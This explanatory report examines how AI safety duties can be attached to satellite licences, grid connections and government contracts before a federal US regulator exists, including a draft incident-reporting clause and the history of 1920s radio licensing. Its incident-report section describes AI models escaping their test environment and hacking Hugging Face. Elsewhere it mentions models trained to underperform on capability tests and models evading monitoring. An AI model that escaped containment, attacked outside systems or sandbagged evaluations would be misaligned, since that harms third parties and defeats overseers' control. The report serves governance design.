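# Attaching AI safety obligations to infrastructure before a regulator exists

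## What it means to attach a safety duty to infrastructure

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio communications in the United States, licensed the rocket and satellite company SpaceX to deploy up to one million satellites as orbital data centres. An orbital data centre is a satellite or fleet of satellites that runs computing workloads in space, in this case mainly artificial intelligence (AI). SpaceX calls the fleet Starmind. The order is 14 pages long, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). SpaceX must begin deployment by November 2033, have half the fleet in orbit by November 2038, and tell the FCC twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and withdrawn. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* lists these terms but mentions none about the AI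 that the satellites may run. No federal statute tasks any American agency with overseeing that AI.

Attaching an AI safety duty to infrastructure means making the duty a term of a permission or contract that the operator needs. The operator gets the permission or contract, and in return it must, for example, report serious AI incidents at the facility. A company can release software to millions of people without anyone's approval, but a satellite needs radio frequencies, an undersea cable needs a place to come ashore, and a large data centre needs a connection to the electricity grid. These projects often also need a government customer to be profitable. Each of these things is controlled by a "granting authority", such as a spectrum regulator, a grid company or a government buyer, which can refuse the operator and can often agree on terms instead.

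A safety duty attached to infrastructure binds only the party that accepts it, and the owner of the machines is often not the developer of the AI. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) describes SpaceX's partnership with the AI developer Anthropic, which has shown interest in orbital data centres, and SpaceX's talks with Google. If SpaceX ran another company's model in orbit, a duty in SpaceX's licence would bind SpaceX, but it would bind the model's developer only if SpaceX included it in their contract.

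### The five instruments

A licence condition is a duty written into a regulator's permission to build or operate. An operator that breaches it risks losing money or the permission itself. The duty can come from the applicant's own promises. In a 2026 grant for a satellite named Earendil-1, the FCC required the operator, Reflect Orbital, to keep to the specifications and "commitments set forth by the applicant". If an AI company described its safety practices in a licence application, the same wording in the licence could make that voluntary policy an obligation.

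Spectrum rights allow an operator to transmit on particular radio frequencies. A landing right, usually called market access for satellites, allows a foreign satellite signal or an undersea cable to reach a country's territory. A national regulator or ministry grants both, and operators want them so they can serve customers in that country. A satellite operator can lose those customers while its satellite stays in orbit and continues to serve everyone else.

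An interconnection agreement is a contract between a network's owner, often a private company, and another network, generator or large electricity user that wants to connect to it. A data centre operator needs the connection for electricity. It can lose the connection, or its place in the queue for one, and be left with expensive computers that earn no revenue.

A procurement clause is a term in a purchase contract that the supplier must meet to sell to the buyer. A government department signs as the customer. The supplier wants the revenue, and if it breaches the clause, it can lose payment, the contract or the chance to bid again.

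A sunset provision ends a duty on a stated date or event unless someone renews it. It is written into one of the other four instruments or a statute. It reverses the usual risk, because the duty lapses to the operator's benefit if the authority forgets to act. Legislators also put sunsets on their own powers. A draft federal AI law of June 2026 would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

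### AI safety law in late 2026

Whether an AI regulator exists depends on the jurisdiction, and the European Union already has one. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a survey of more than 40 regulatory documents as they stood in January 2026, reports that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Extra duties apply to models whose capabilities pose a "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread at scale across the European market. A voluntary Code of Practice lets developers show that they comply. Those who sign it must confirm a written safety framework at least two weeks before they put a model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. They must also hold back or withdraw a model if they find its risks unacceptable.

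These European duties attach to the model and its provider, which the Act defines as the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and distributes it under its own brand. A company that only rents out computing capacity does not fit that definition. An infrastructure condition could therefore cover companies that the model rules do not, even where a regulator exists.

For China, the same survey lists a cybersecurity law, a personal information law and three sets of rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. The generative AI rules are still "interim measures", and the list includes no general AI statute. An operator in China is therefore already subject to several laws and rules, most of which deal with data or with services offered to users.

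The gap is widest in the United States, at the federal level. State legislatures have moved first. Roll Call lists safety laws for frontier AI, the most capable models, in California, New York and Illinois. The Illinois measure, Senate Bill 315, passed the legislature in May 2026 and aims for transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

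The federal government has put pressure on state laws of this kind but has not yet replaced them. Arroyo explains in the legal publication Lawfare that President Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to act against state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". It also directs two presidential advisers to propose a federal framework that would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. The advisers must leave some subjects to the states, including data centre infrastructure and state government procurement. This exception is useful to anyone drafting an infrastructure duty, since a state that lost its power over models might keep its power over the buildings that house them and over its own purchases.

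Congress is discussing several replacements. The June draft came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its frontier provisions cover transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Sacha Haworth, director of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, objected in the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In July the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a federal under secretary, who would also license the outside verifiers, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). As of September, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was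 the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. By then Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft too would override state AI laws.

Until one of these bills passes, no federal official has a statutory duty to receive a frontier developer's incident report or to license the people who check its safety claims, and the power to block a model is still only a proposal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard is more likely now that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Anyone who writes an infrastructure duty today should expect a federal regulator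 to appear while the duty is in force.

### Three senses of "binding"

People who call a duty binding may mean one of three things. A duty is *enforceable in law* if the authority can impose a loss for breach and a court would uphold it. It is *followed in practice* if operators do what it requires, whether or not anyone could force them. It is *carried into later law* if a legislature or a later regulator makes it a general rule that also covers operators who never accepted the original condition.

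American rules on orbital debris, the dead satellites and fragments left in space, show how these can come apart. In a letter of July 2026 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr (2026), traced the agency's authority over debris to a finding it made in 2004: it may adopt such rules where they support its management of spectrum, because they protect communications equipment in orbit. Operators treat the rules as real. SpaceX submitted a debris plan for Starmind, which the FCC accepted only for altitudes below 600 km, according to Canales (2026), in *Starmind*. (A plan on file is weaker evidence of compliance than a satellite brought down on time.)

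It is unclear whether the rules would hold up in court. Brian Babin and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee (2026), wrote to Carr in February that Congress has never given the FCC authority over space safety or debris. They rely on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court held that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute merely because it is permissible. The rules the FCC adopted later in 2026 still included the disputed safety duties, some of which repeated existing rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Defends Satellite Licensing Order*. In July, Babin and Lofgren warned that they would consider "all appropriate legislative and oversight tools". After 22 years, operators plan around the debris rules, but the leaders of the responsible House committee deny that the rules have a basis in statute.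 An AI duty could end up in the same position, so its drafter should decide in advance whether compliance in practice or clear legal authority matters more.

### The case for and the case against

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes one of the fuller arguments for regulating AI through physical infrastructure in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Belfield proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on oversight, so that a developer that refused risk assessments, security standards and audits could not get enough chips for a frontier training run. Frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", Belfield writes, and on chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between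 six and 59 manufacturers. A government would therefore need to watch perhaps five to ten large firms.

Belfield was designing new rules for AI. Attaching duties to existing permissions uses the same leverage without waiting for new rules, and its main attraction is speed. SpaceX filed its Starmind application on 30 January 2026 (FCC, 2026) and had its licence less than ten months later. No federal AI bill moved from draft to law in that time. The FCC could act because it relied on a 1934 communications statute, and it already has staff who read applications, collect reports and follow up missed deadlines.

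The authority also has more leverage before construction, when the operator could lose the whole project by refusing a condition and would lose little by accepting it. Once the operator has spent the money, withdrawing permission could also harm the customers, lenders and public services that have come to depend on the facility, so a threat to do so is less credible. Belfield expects the data centre for a frontier training run in 2030 to need about five gigawatts of power and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, so an authority that sets a condition early would have a great deal of leverage.

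A safety duty attached to a permission is only as strong as the operator's need for that permission. A developer cannot train a frontier model anywhere without advanced chips, but a developer without an orbital licence can use a data centre on the ground. Doing so would probably save money, since the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed put computing in orbit at roughly one and a half to more than three times the cost on Earth. Belfield also concedes that the argument weakens if better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduce the need for huge concentrations of chips.

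The most common objection is that these agencies would be working outside their expertise. In *With Chevron Deference Gone, the FCC's Ability to Regulate Outer Space*, James Dunstan, senior counsel at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that NASA has the expertise on debris and the FCC does not, and predicts that the FCC's rules "probably won't survive" in court. The objection is stronger for AI, because debris can at least damage the communications satellites that the FCC exists to protect, whereas judging whether a model is safe has little to do with radio. Carr welcomed the Starmind licence as a step into "the era of super intelligence", but AI safety is not among the four grounds on which he says the FCC may review a satellite application, which are interference, efficient use of spectrum, foreign ownership and debris.

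One answer is to give the granting authority only simple tasks, such as checking that a report arrived, and to leave technical judgement to a more expert body. That requires agencies to work together. Tokos finds little sign of such cooperation in American space policy, where the FCC licenses spectrum, the Federal Aviation Administration oversees launches and a third agency represents federal users of spectrum.

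Others object that licensing lets an agency and an applicant settle matters that affect people who have no say in the process. Gregory Radisic, a lawyer and teaching fellow at Bond University in Australia, told Newsweek that "decisions with global consequences should not be made through domestic licensing alone" and wants coordination through United Nations bodies. He was speaking of crowded orbits, but the worry also applies to AI duties. The Starmind proceeding was open to comment, and Amazon's satellite subsidiary, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse the licence. The FCC turned all three down. Two were SpaceX's competitors and the third represents astronomers, and these are roughly the groups that can be expected to follow a satellite docket. If an AI duty were proposed there, its critics and supporters could comment only if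 they knew the docket existed. Interconnection agreements and purchase contracts can be even harder to follow, because two parties may negotiate the terms in private and publish them late or never.

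## Which AI safety duties can be written into a permission or contract

Engineers can measure compliance with the conditions in SpaceX's Starmind licence. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists spectrum restrictions, interference safeguards and deployment deadlines, all of which the FCC can check without knowing what the satellites compute. A spectrum regulator, a grid company or a purchasing office can enforce an AI safety duty only if compliance can be checked in the same way.

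A safety duty can be written into a permission or contract if it passes four tests. First, an outsider must be able to check compliance from a document, a meter or a visit. Second, the drafter must be able to state the event or size that triggers the duty without judging what a model is capable of. "A site that draws more than 100 megawatts" is a usable trigger, but "a model that could help someone build a weapon" is not. Third, the duty must fall on the party that signs, since the owner of a data centre cannot promise what customers will do inside their own software. Fourth, the duty must make sense for a single site or network. A duty to lock the doors does, but a duty that covers every copy of a model does not, because a developer can train the model in one building and run copies in twenty others.

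Proposals for AI governance contain ten duties that a drafter might borrow. Eight pass the tests, though several need careful wording: reports of large computing clusters, customer identification by cloud providers, log retention, incident reports, security of model weights, chip location checks, inspector access, and a tested ability to shut workloads down. The other two, evaluation before deployment and limits on training runs, fail most of the tests.

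### Cloud providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that supply computing power act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Other industries already work this way. Airlines must keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and banks have similar duties to prevent money laundering. Compute providers would secure the machines, keep records of their use, verify facts about customers and, in some cases, cut customers off. These roles are meant to support rules on developers. The proposal also covers companies that run their own data centres, so that a developer could not avoid it by calling its computing "internal".

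The proposal depends on what a provider can see. To bill a customer, a provider must know which chips the customer used and for how long. Together with basic technical data, this can reveal the type of work, such as training a model or running a finished one, and how much computing it used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. The customers in that work were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who are. A provider also cannot tell which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

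Reports of large clusters need only the first kind of information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required cloud providers to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with network links above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing threshold takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their peak rate. An owner knows both numbers before ordering the equipment, and the authority can compare the report with the site's electricity use. This comparison can check only the cluster's size, because a climate simulation can draw as much power as an AI training run. Ansari found no published study of how often an inspector relying on power data would be wrong.

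The same order required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to report any who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers who use frontier-scale computing. Customer identification suits a licence because the provider already signs a contract with each customer and an auditor can sample the records. However, a customer can avoid notice by dividing the work. Ansari cites an analysis in which a developer could hide the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate jobs, each too small to be noticed. A condition on one site cannot catch this if the jobs run at several companies, so identification works better in a permission that covers a provider's whole network.

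Log retention requires the provider to keep records that it mostly creates anyway. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every workload in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour), with details such as the user and the type of chip, to verify that the companies have slowed down AI research. They conclude that basic logs are too easy to manipulate for this, although extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. A licence condition can require much less of the logs, because an investigator needs to know whose software ran, on which machines and when. The clause should therefore fix a retention period, require a protected copy and exclude the content of customers' work, which would raise privacy objections and add little.

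Governments have adopted little of this. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended the cluster reports. Ansari treats the order as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, but that seems generous, because the order lasted only fifteen months and nobody tested its reports against a company determined to mislead. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all relied on self-reported computing figures from companies. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so a granting authority that required cluster reports or customer identification would fill a gap.

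### Duties that belong to a site

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Much of their protection is physical or depends on the local network, so a site licence is a natural place to require it. Belfield points to a security scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can "likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and one at SL5 can resist the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3 and that the highest levels might require help from intelligence agencies.

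A licence could name a security level and require a certificate from an outside security auditor, so the granting authority would not have to judge the defences itself. The drafter still has to divide the duties between the site's owner and the developer. The owner controls the doors, the staff and the network, while the developer decides which of its employees may access the model weights. An owner asked to sign for both will either refuse the condition or accept one it cannot meet.

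To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a reply after ten milliseconds places it within 1,500 kilometres. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The result is usually precise only to the level of a country, which is enough to show that chips have not left a permitted region. This matters most for export licences, but is of little use for a satellite that crosses many countries in a day.

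Physical inspection needs no new technology. An inspector can count chips, compare the logs with the electricity meter and test the locks, although visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nobody can visit a satellite, so an orbital data centre would need inspections before launch and at its ground stations. Models are harder to inspect than buildings. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the assessors a high level of access but had the right to redact non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

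An access clause should separate the right to see information from the right to publish it. The operator may have good reason to keep trade secrets out of a public report, but it should not be able to remove them from the authority's copy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan for similar access. Embedded evaluators from several outside organisations would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk teams, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. A licence or contract could make this plan binding. The authority would also have to define who qualifies as an inspector. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the public registry need not be fully running until January 2029.

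Cloud companies already suspend accounts and withdraw chips from customers, so most large data centres can stop a workload. Heim and colleagues had in mind using this ability in cases such as an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A licence can require a regular drill in which the operator receives an order, stops a test workload and records how many minutes it took, while someone from the authority watches. The drill takes place on a scheduled date, and the observer needs a clock but no knowledge of AI. The clause must also name the people who may order a real shutdown and list the services, such as hospital systems, that must keep running. A grid company can cut off a whole site, but that is much less selective. Either method stops only the copies of a model that run at that site.

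### Licences built into chips

A stronger version of the shutdown duty would build the permission into the chip hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which checks everything that goes in and out. The guarantee processor could require an operating licence, a digital certificate signed by an authority and valid for a fixed period.

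Suppose a developer passes an audit and receives a certificate valid for three months. Before each large job, the guarantee processor checks the certificate's signature and date. If the developer then breaks a rule, the authority does not renew the certificate, and the chip stops accepting large jobs when it expires. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. A chip's owner controls which signals reach it, and so could block a command to stop, but cannot forge a renewal.

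An expiry date on a chip has the opposite effect to a sunset provision, because the operator's machines stop if the authority forgets to renew the certificate. Petrie and colleagues would soften this with a "baseline ruleset" of tasks that the chip always permits, such as work on small clusters or the use of models that authorities have approved as safe. But owners could refuse updates to the baseline, and the authority might then never be able to correct a mistake in it.

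Such a licence would pass all four tests if the hardware existed. The owner of the chips signs, the trigger can be a date or the size of a cluster, and compliance is automatic. Trust in the hardware is a separate problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) lists what it would take for rival states to rely on these chips, including a registry of factories, chips and data centres, permanent oversight of production, and laboratory tests on a random sample. If inspectors test a share *p* of the finished devices and an attacker has slipped in *n* compromised ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If they test one device in a thousand, that chance is 63% with a thousand compromised devices and below 10% with a hundred. Sampling therefore works better against someone who needs thousands of altered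 chips to train a model than against a thief, who according to Aarne and Petrie might need only one to extract a model's weights.

Ansari's paper sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into four groups by readiness, from ready for use to speculative. The ready group includes cloud billing records, workload classification among cooperative customers, power monitoring, physical inspection and cloud account suspension. Customer identification, software-based location checks and chip registries come next because they need some engineering or coordination between companies. Chips that count their own operations, enforce licences or prove how a developer trained a model still need research.

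Ansari cites one estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if manufacturers started now, a granting authority could not count on these chips before about 2032. A permission that lasts beyond then could oblige the operator to install licence-capable chips when they become available, but the duties that apply from the first day have to rely on records, meters, visits and account controls.

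### Why training limits and evaluations fit badly

Belfield's plan for domestic regulation would eventually have regulators approve large training runs before they begin and authorise the release of high-risk models after independent tests. A granting authority that wanted to approve training runs itself would need to decide which ones are large enough to matter. The cutoff is usually set by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10<sup>26</sup> had become a standard for extra scrutiny and expected the figure to rise over time.

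Two years later, the higher threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations already misses much of the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer operations than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> because frontier training runs had grown so quickly. If the EU had adopted it, most of the year's Claude models would not have been presumed to pose systemic risk.

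*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because a dangerous model might soon need no more than an unmonitored cluster. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the largest Claude models having used more, and that the most dangerous abilities might still require a lot of compute. Nesov's figures for individual models are guesses. Even on this more cautious reading, a rule set at 10<sup>26</sup> would leave out several models that people regarded as frontier systems when they were released.

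Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold. Ansari describes how a company could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its output to train a smaller model that falls under the threshold. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can add new abilities and typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. A model can also perform better by spending more computing time on each answer, which a limit on training does not cover.

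OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) responds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this does not account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Radar Digital cites Kaplan's data on three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do and how well it can evade monitoring. These may be better measures, but they require judgement that a spectrum regulator or grid company cannot make.

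The cluster trigger in Executive Order 14110 is more reliable because it depends on the machines, so nobody has to add up the jobs that went into a model. Better algorithms still affect it. A cluster running at the order's threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eleven and a half days. A cluster one fifth of that size would not have to report and could finish the same run in about two months. (Real training runs below the peak rate, so both would take longer.) A drafter should therefore set the trigger well below the order's figure and review it regularly. Setting a reporting trigger too low creates some unnecessary paperwork. Setting a training limit too low could stop harmless research, and setting it too high would give false assurance.

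A limit on training runs also fails the test of scale, because a developer that reaches the limit in one building can continue in another, perhaps in a country without such a condition. To stop this, an authority would have to follow the model from site to site, which is the work of an AI regulator.

Evaluation before deployment has most of the same problems and some of its own. The owner of a data centre does not choose when a customer releases a model and usually cannot see whether the customer tested it. Someone must also decide whether the test results are good enough. Petrie and colleagues add that developers might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and they call designing tests that resist this a very difficult open problem. An authority that only checked that a test report existed could certify models it did not understand.

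When a government buys a model, the supplier may be the developer. The government decides when its own staff may start using the system, and it can refuse to accept delivery until an expert body has tested it. The government can therefore use a procurement clause to require evaluation of the product it is buying, but not to control what the developer releases to everyone else.

### A clause for incident reports

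A duty to report serious AI incidents is harder to write into a permission than it sounds. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. California already had a law on reporting such incidents, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), but the state said the Hugging Face hack did not meet its reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

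OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or under evaluation, which would close the gap that the July incident exposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants to define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" is a problem for an infrastructure clause, though, because someone must then judge what a model might have achieved, which is harder than recognising an event that has already happened.

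A condition in a data centre's licence might read as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

> The Licensee shall report to the Authority's incident officer each of the following events at the Facility, whether the AI model concerned is in training, under test or in commercial use:
>
> (a) an AI model gains access to a computer system outside the Facility without the system owner's permission;
>
> (b) an AI model continues to run, or restarts, after the Licensee or a customer has ordered it to stop;
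>
> (c) a person or an AI model copies model weights out of the Facility without authorisation.
>
> The Licensee shall send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of the event, stating the time, the customer, what happened and whether the model is still running. Within 15 days it shall send a full report on the systems affected, the computing used, the probable cause and the steps taken. It shall preserve all related logs for two years. The Licensee shall require every customer that uses more than 1,000 AI chips at the Facility to notify it of such an event within 12 hours.

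The licensee must report, because it is the only party the authority can penalise under the licence. It often will not know what a customer's model has done, so the last sentence of the clause gives the customer a duty to notify it. If OpenAI's July tests had run in a rented data centre under this condition, paragraph (a) would have covered the hack, but the owner would probably have heard about it only from OpenAI or Hugging Face. Without the customer's duty to notify, the owner could truthfully say that it had nothing to report.

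The trigger is three events that an engineer can confirm from logs or a complaint. Paragraph (a) may still cover too much. Each time a criminal used a commercial model to break into a computer, the provider could have to file a report, and a large provider might send hundreds. The drafter could limit the paragraph to access that no person had instructed. That is closer to the real concern, but the company could then dispute whether someone had instructed the access. Neither version would require a report when a model tries to escape and fails.

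The deadline has two stages because a company knows little on the first day and would have an incentive to delay if its first message had to be complete. The notice leaves out the model's design and weights so that the authority does not have to guard another company's most valuable secrets. It goes to a named officer, who only has to record it and pass it to a more expert body. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. A granting authority with no AI staff should expect to find that sorting even harder.

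### Which instrument suits which duty

A duty that is sensible in one instrument can be awkward in another. A grid company can check a report about power demand, but it has no reason to hold the names of a cloud provider's customers. A government buyer can demand a great deal about the system it is paying for, but much less about the supplier's other work. For sunset provisions, the last column of the table describes what should happen on the end date.

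| Duty | Licence condition | Spectrum or landing right | Interconnection agreement | Procurement clause | Sunset provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of large clusters | Good | Good for orbital data centres | Good; the meter offers a check | Possible for sites that serve the contract | End when a regulator collects the same data |
| Customer identification | Good, best across a whole network | Possible for customers in the territory | Poor | Possible for shared sites | End when a general rule replaces it |
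| Log retention | Good | Possible | Poor | Good for the buyer's workloads | Keep existing logs for their full term |
| Incident reports | Good | Good | Possible if an outside body receives them | Good | End when a statutory report replaces them |
| Security of model weights | Good with an outside certificate | Possible | Poor | Good | Renew with an updated standard |
| Chip location checks | Good for buildings | Poor for satellites | Possible | Possible | Renew while the chips remain sensitive |
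| Inspector access | Good | Possible before launch and at ground stations | Possible for electrical equipment | Good | End with the duties that it checks |
| Tested shutdown | Good | Good | Good | Possible for the buyer's workloads | Keep while the site operates |
| Evaluation before deployment | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good for the purchased model only | End with the contract |
| Limits on training runs | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Give any numerical limit an early end date |

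## Who has the legal power to attach a condition

A duty that suits an instrument well still has no legal force if the authority that imposed it lacked the power to do so. In the United States, a drafter has to answer four questions in order, because there is no point in defending a duty against a free speech challenge if no statute permits it.

1. Does a statute let this authority set conditions, or only check that applicants qualify?
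2. Does the duty serve the purpose for which the statute gave that power? Lawyers call this link the nexus.
3. Does the duty burden a constitutional right, such as free speech or property?
4. Does a higher level of government forbid it?

The operator's agreement does not settle any of these questions. In the 1920s a radio company accepted a licence with strict limits, ignored them and won in court, and less than three months later the American system of radio licensing collapsed.

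### Herbert Hoover's radio licences

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, Congress had radio telegraphy in mind. Public broadcasting began in 1921, and within two years there were several hundred stations. The Secretary, Herbert Hoover, first put them all on two frequencies, then assigned each station its own. When frequencies ran out, he limited stations' power and hours so that several could share one. By November 1925, almost 600 stations filled every channel and 175 more applicants were waiting.

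Hoover had already lost one case over these licences. When the licence of Intercity Radio, a wireless telegraph company, expired in November 1921, Hoover refused to issue a new one because he could find no wavelength the company could use without interfering with other stations. The D.C. Circuit, in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), ordered him to issue it. The judges found that Congress had written the rules for radio into the Act and left Hoover only to enforce them. He could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference, but he had to license everyone who met the Act's terms.

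Zenith Radio Corporation's licence of September 1925 allowed it to broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. When the government prosecuted Zenith for broadcasting at other times and on another wavelength, the company admitted doing so but won the case. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that Congress had kept for itself the power to make further regulations. The judge found that Congress had given Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover no rule for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric. Because this was a criminal case, he resolved the ambiguities in the Radio Act of 1912 in Zenith's favour.

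The first ruling let Hoover choose a station's wavelength, but the second left him unable to punish a station that ignored his choice. On 8 July 1926 the acting Attorney General advised that the Act gave Hoover no authority over frequency, transmitting power or hours. The next day Hoover gave up and asked the stations to regulate themselves.

Over the following seven and a half months almost 200 new stations went on the air, using whatever frequencies they liked. Existing stations changed frequency and increased their power and hours. "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard," the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1943. Some broadcasters claimed to own their wavelengths. In December 1926 the President asked for a comprehensive law, and Congress quickly limited the length of licences and made licensees waive any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act of February 1927 set up a five-member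 Federal Radio Commission with wide powers to license and regulate. Under the transitional rule in the U.S. Code, existing licensees faced no penalty for 60 days if they operated without a new licence.

The gap in the Act that defeated Hoover's limit on Zenith's evening broadcasts also undermined the limits in every other licence. If a court struck out an AI clause because it lacked a firm legal basis, the court's reasoning could also undermine older conditions, such as the FCC's debris rules. Congress acted quickly in 1927 partly because anyone with a receiver could hear the problem. Few people would notice if a court struck out a duty to report AI incidents, so a drafter should not count on Congress to act as quickly again.

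### How far a broad statute stretches

The 1927 Act required the regulator to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress carried most of the Act into the Communications Act of 1934, when the FCC took over as regulator. The FCC had no general power to license the national radio networks, but it did license the stations that carried their programmes. It therefore used the public-interest standard to refuse a licence to any station whose network contract contained certain terms, such as a penalty if the station changed its own advertising rates.

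In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the networks' argument that the FCC was a kind of traffic officer, there only to prevent interference. Frequencies were scarce, so the FCC had to choose between applicants who were all technically qualified, and it could not do that on engineering grounds alone. The FCC regulated its licensees' contracts with the networks, which it could not license. Someone drafting AI safety obligations would need the same method to reach a model's developer through the owner of a data centre.

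The phrase "public interest" still has limits, because the Court tied it to the public's interest in "the larger and more effective use of radio". A condition requiring an orbital data centre to be able to switch off its transmitters if software took control of them would serve that purpose. It would be much harder to defend a condition about which models the satellites may run.

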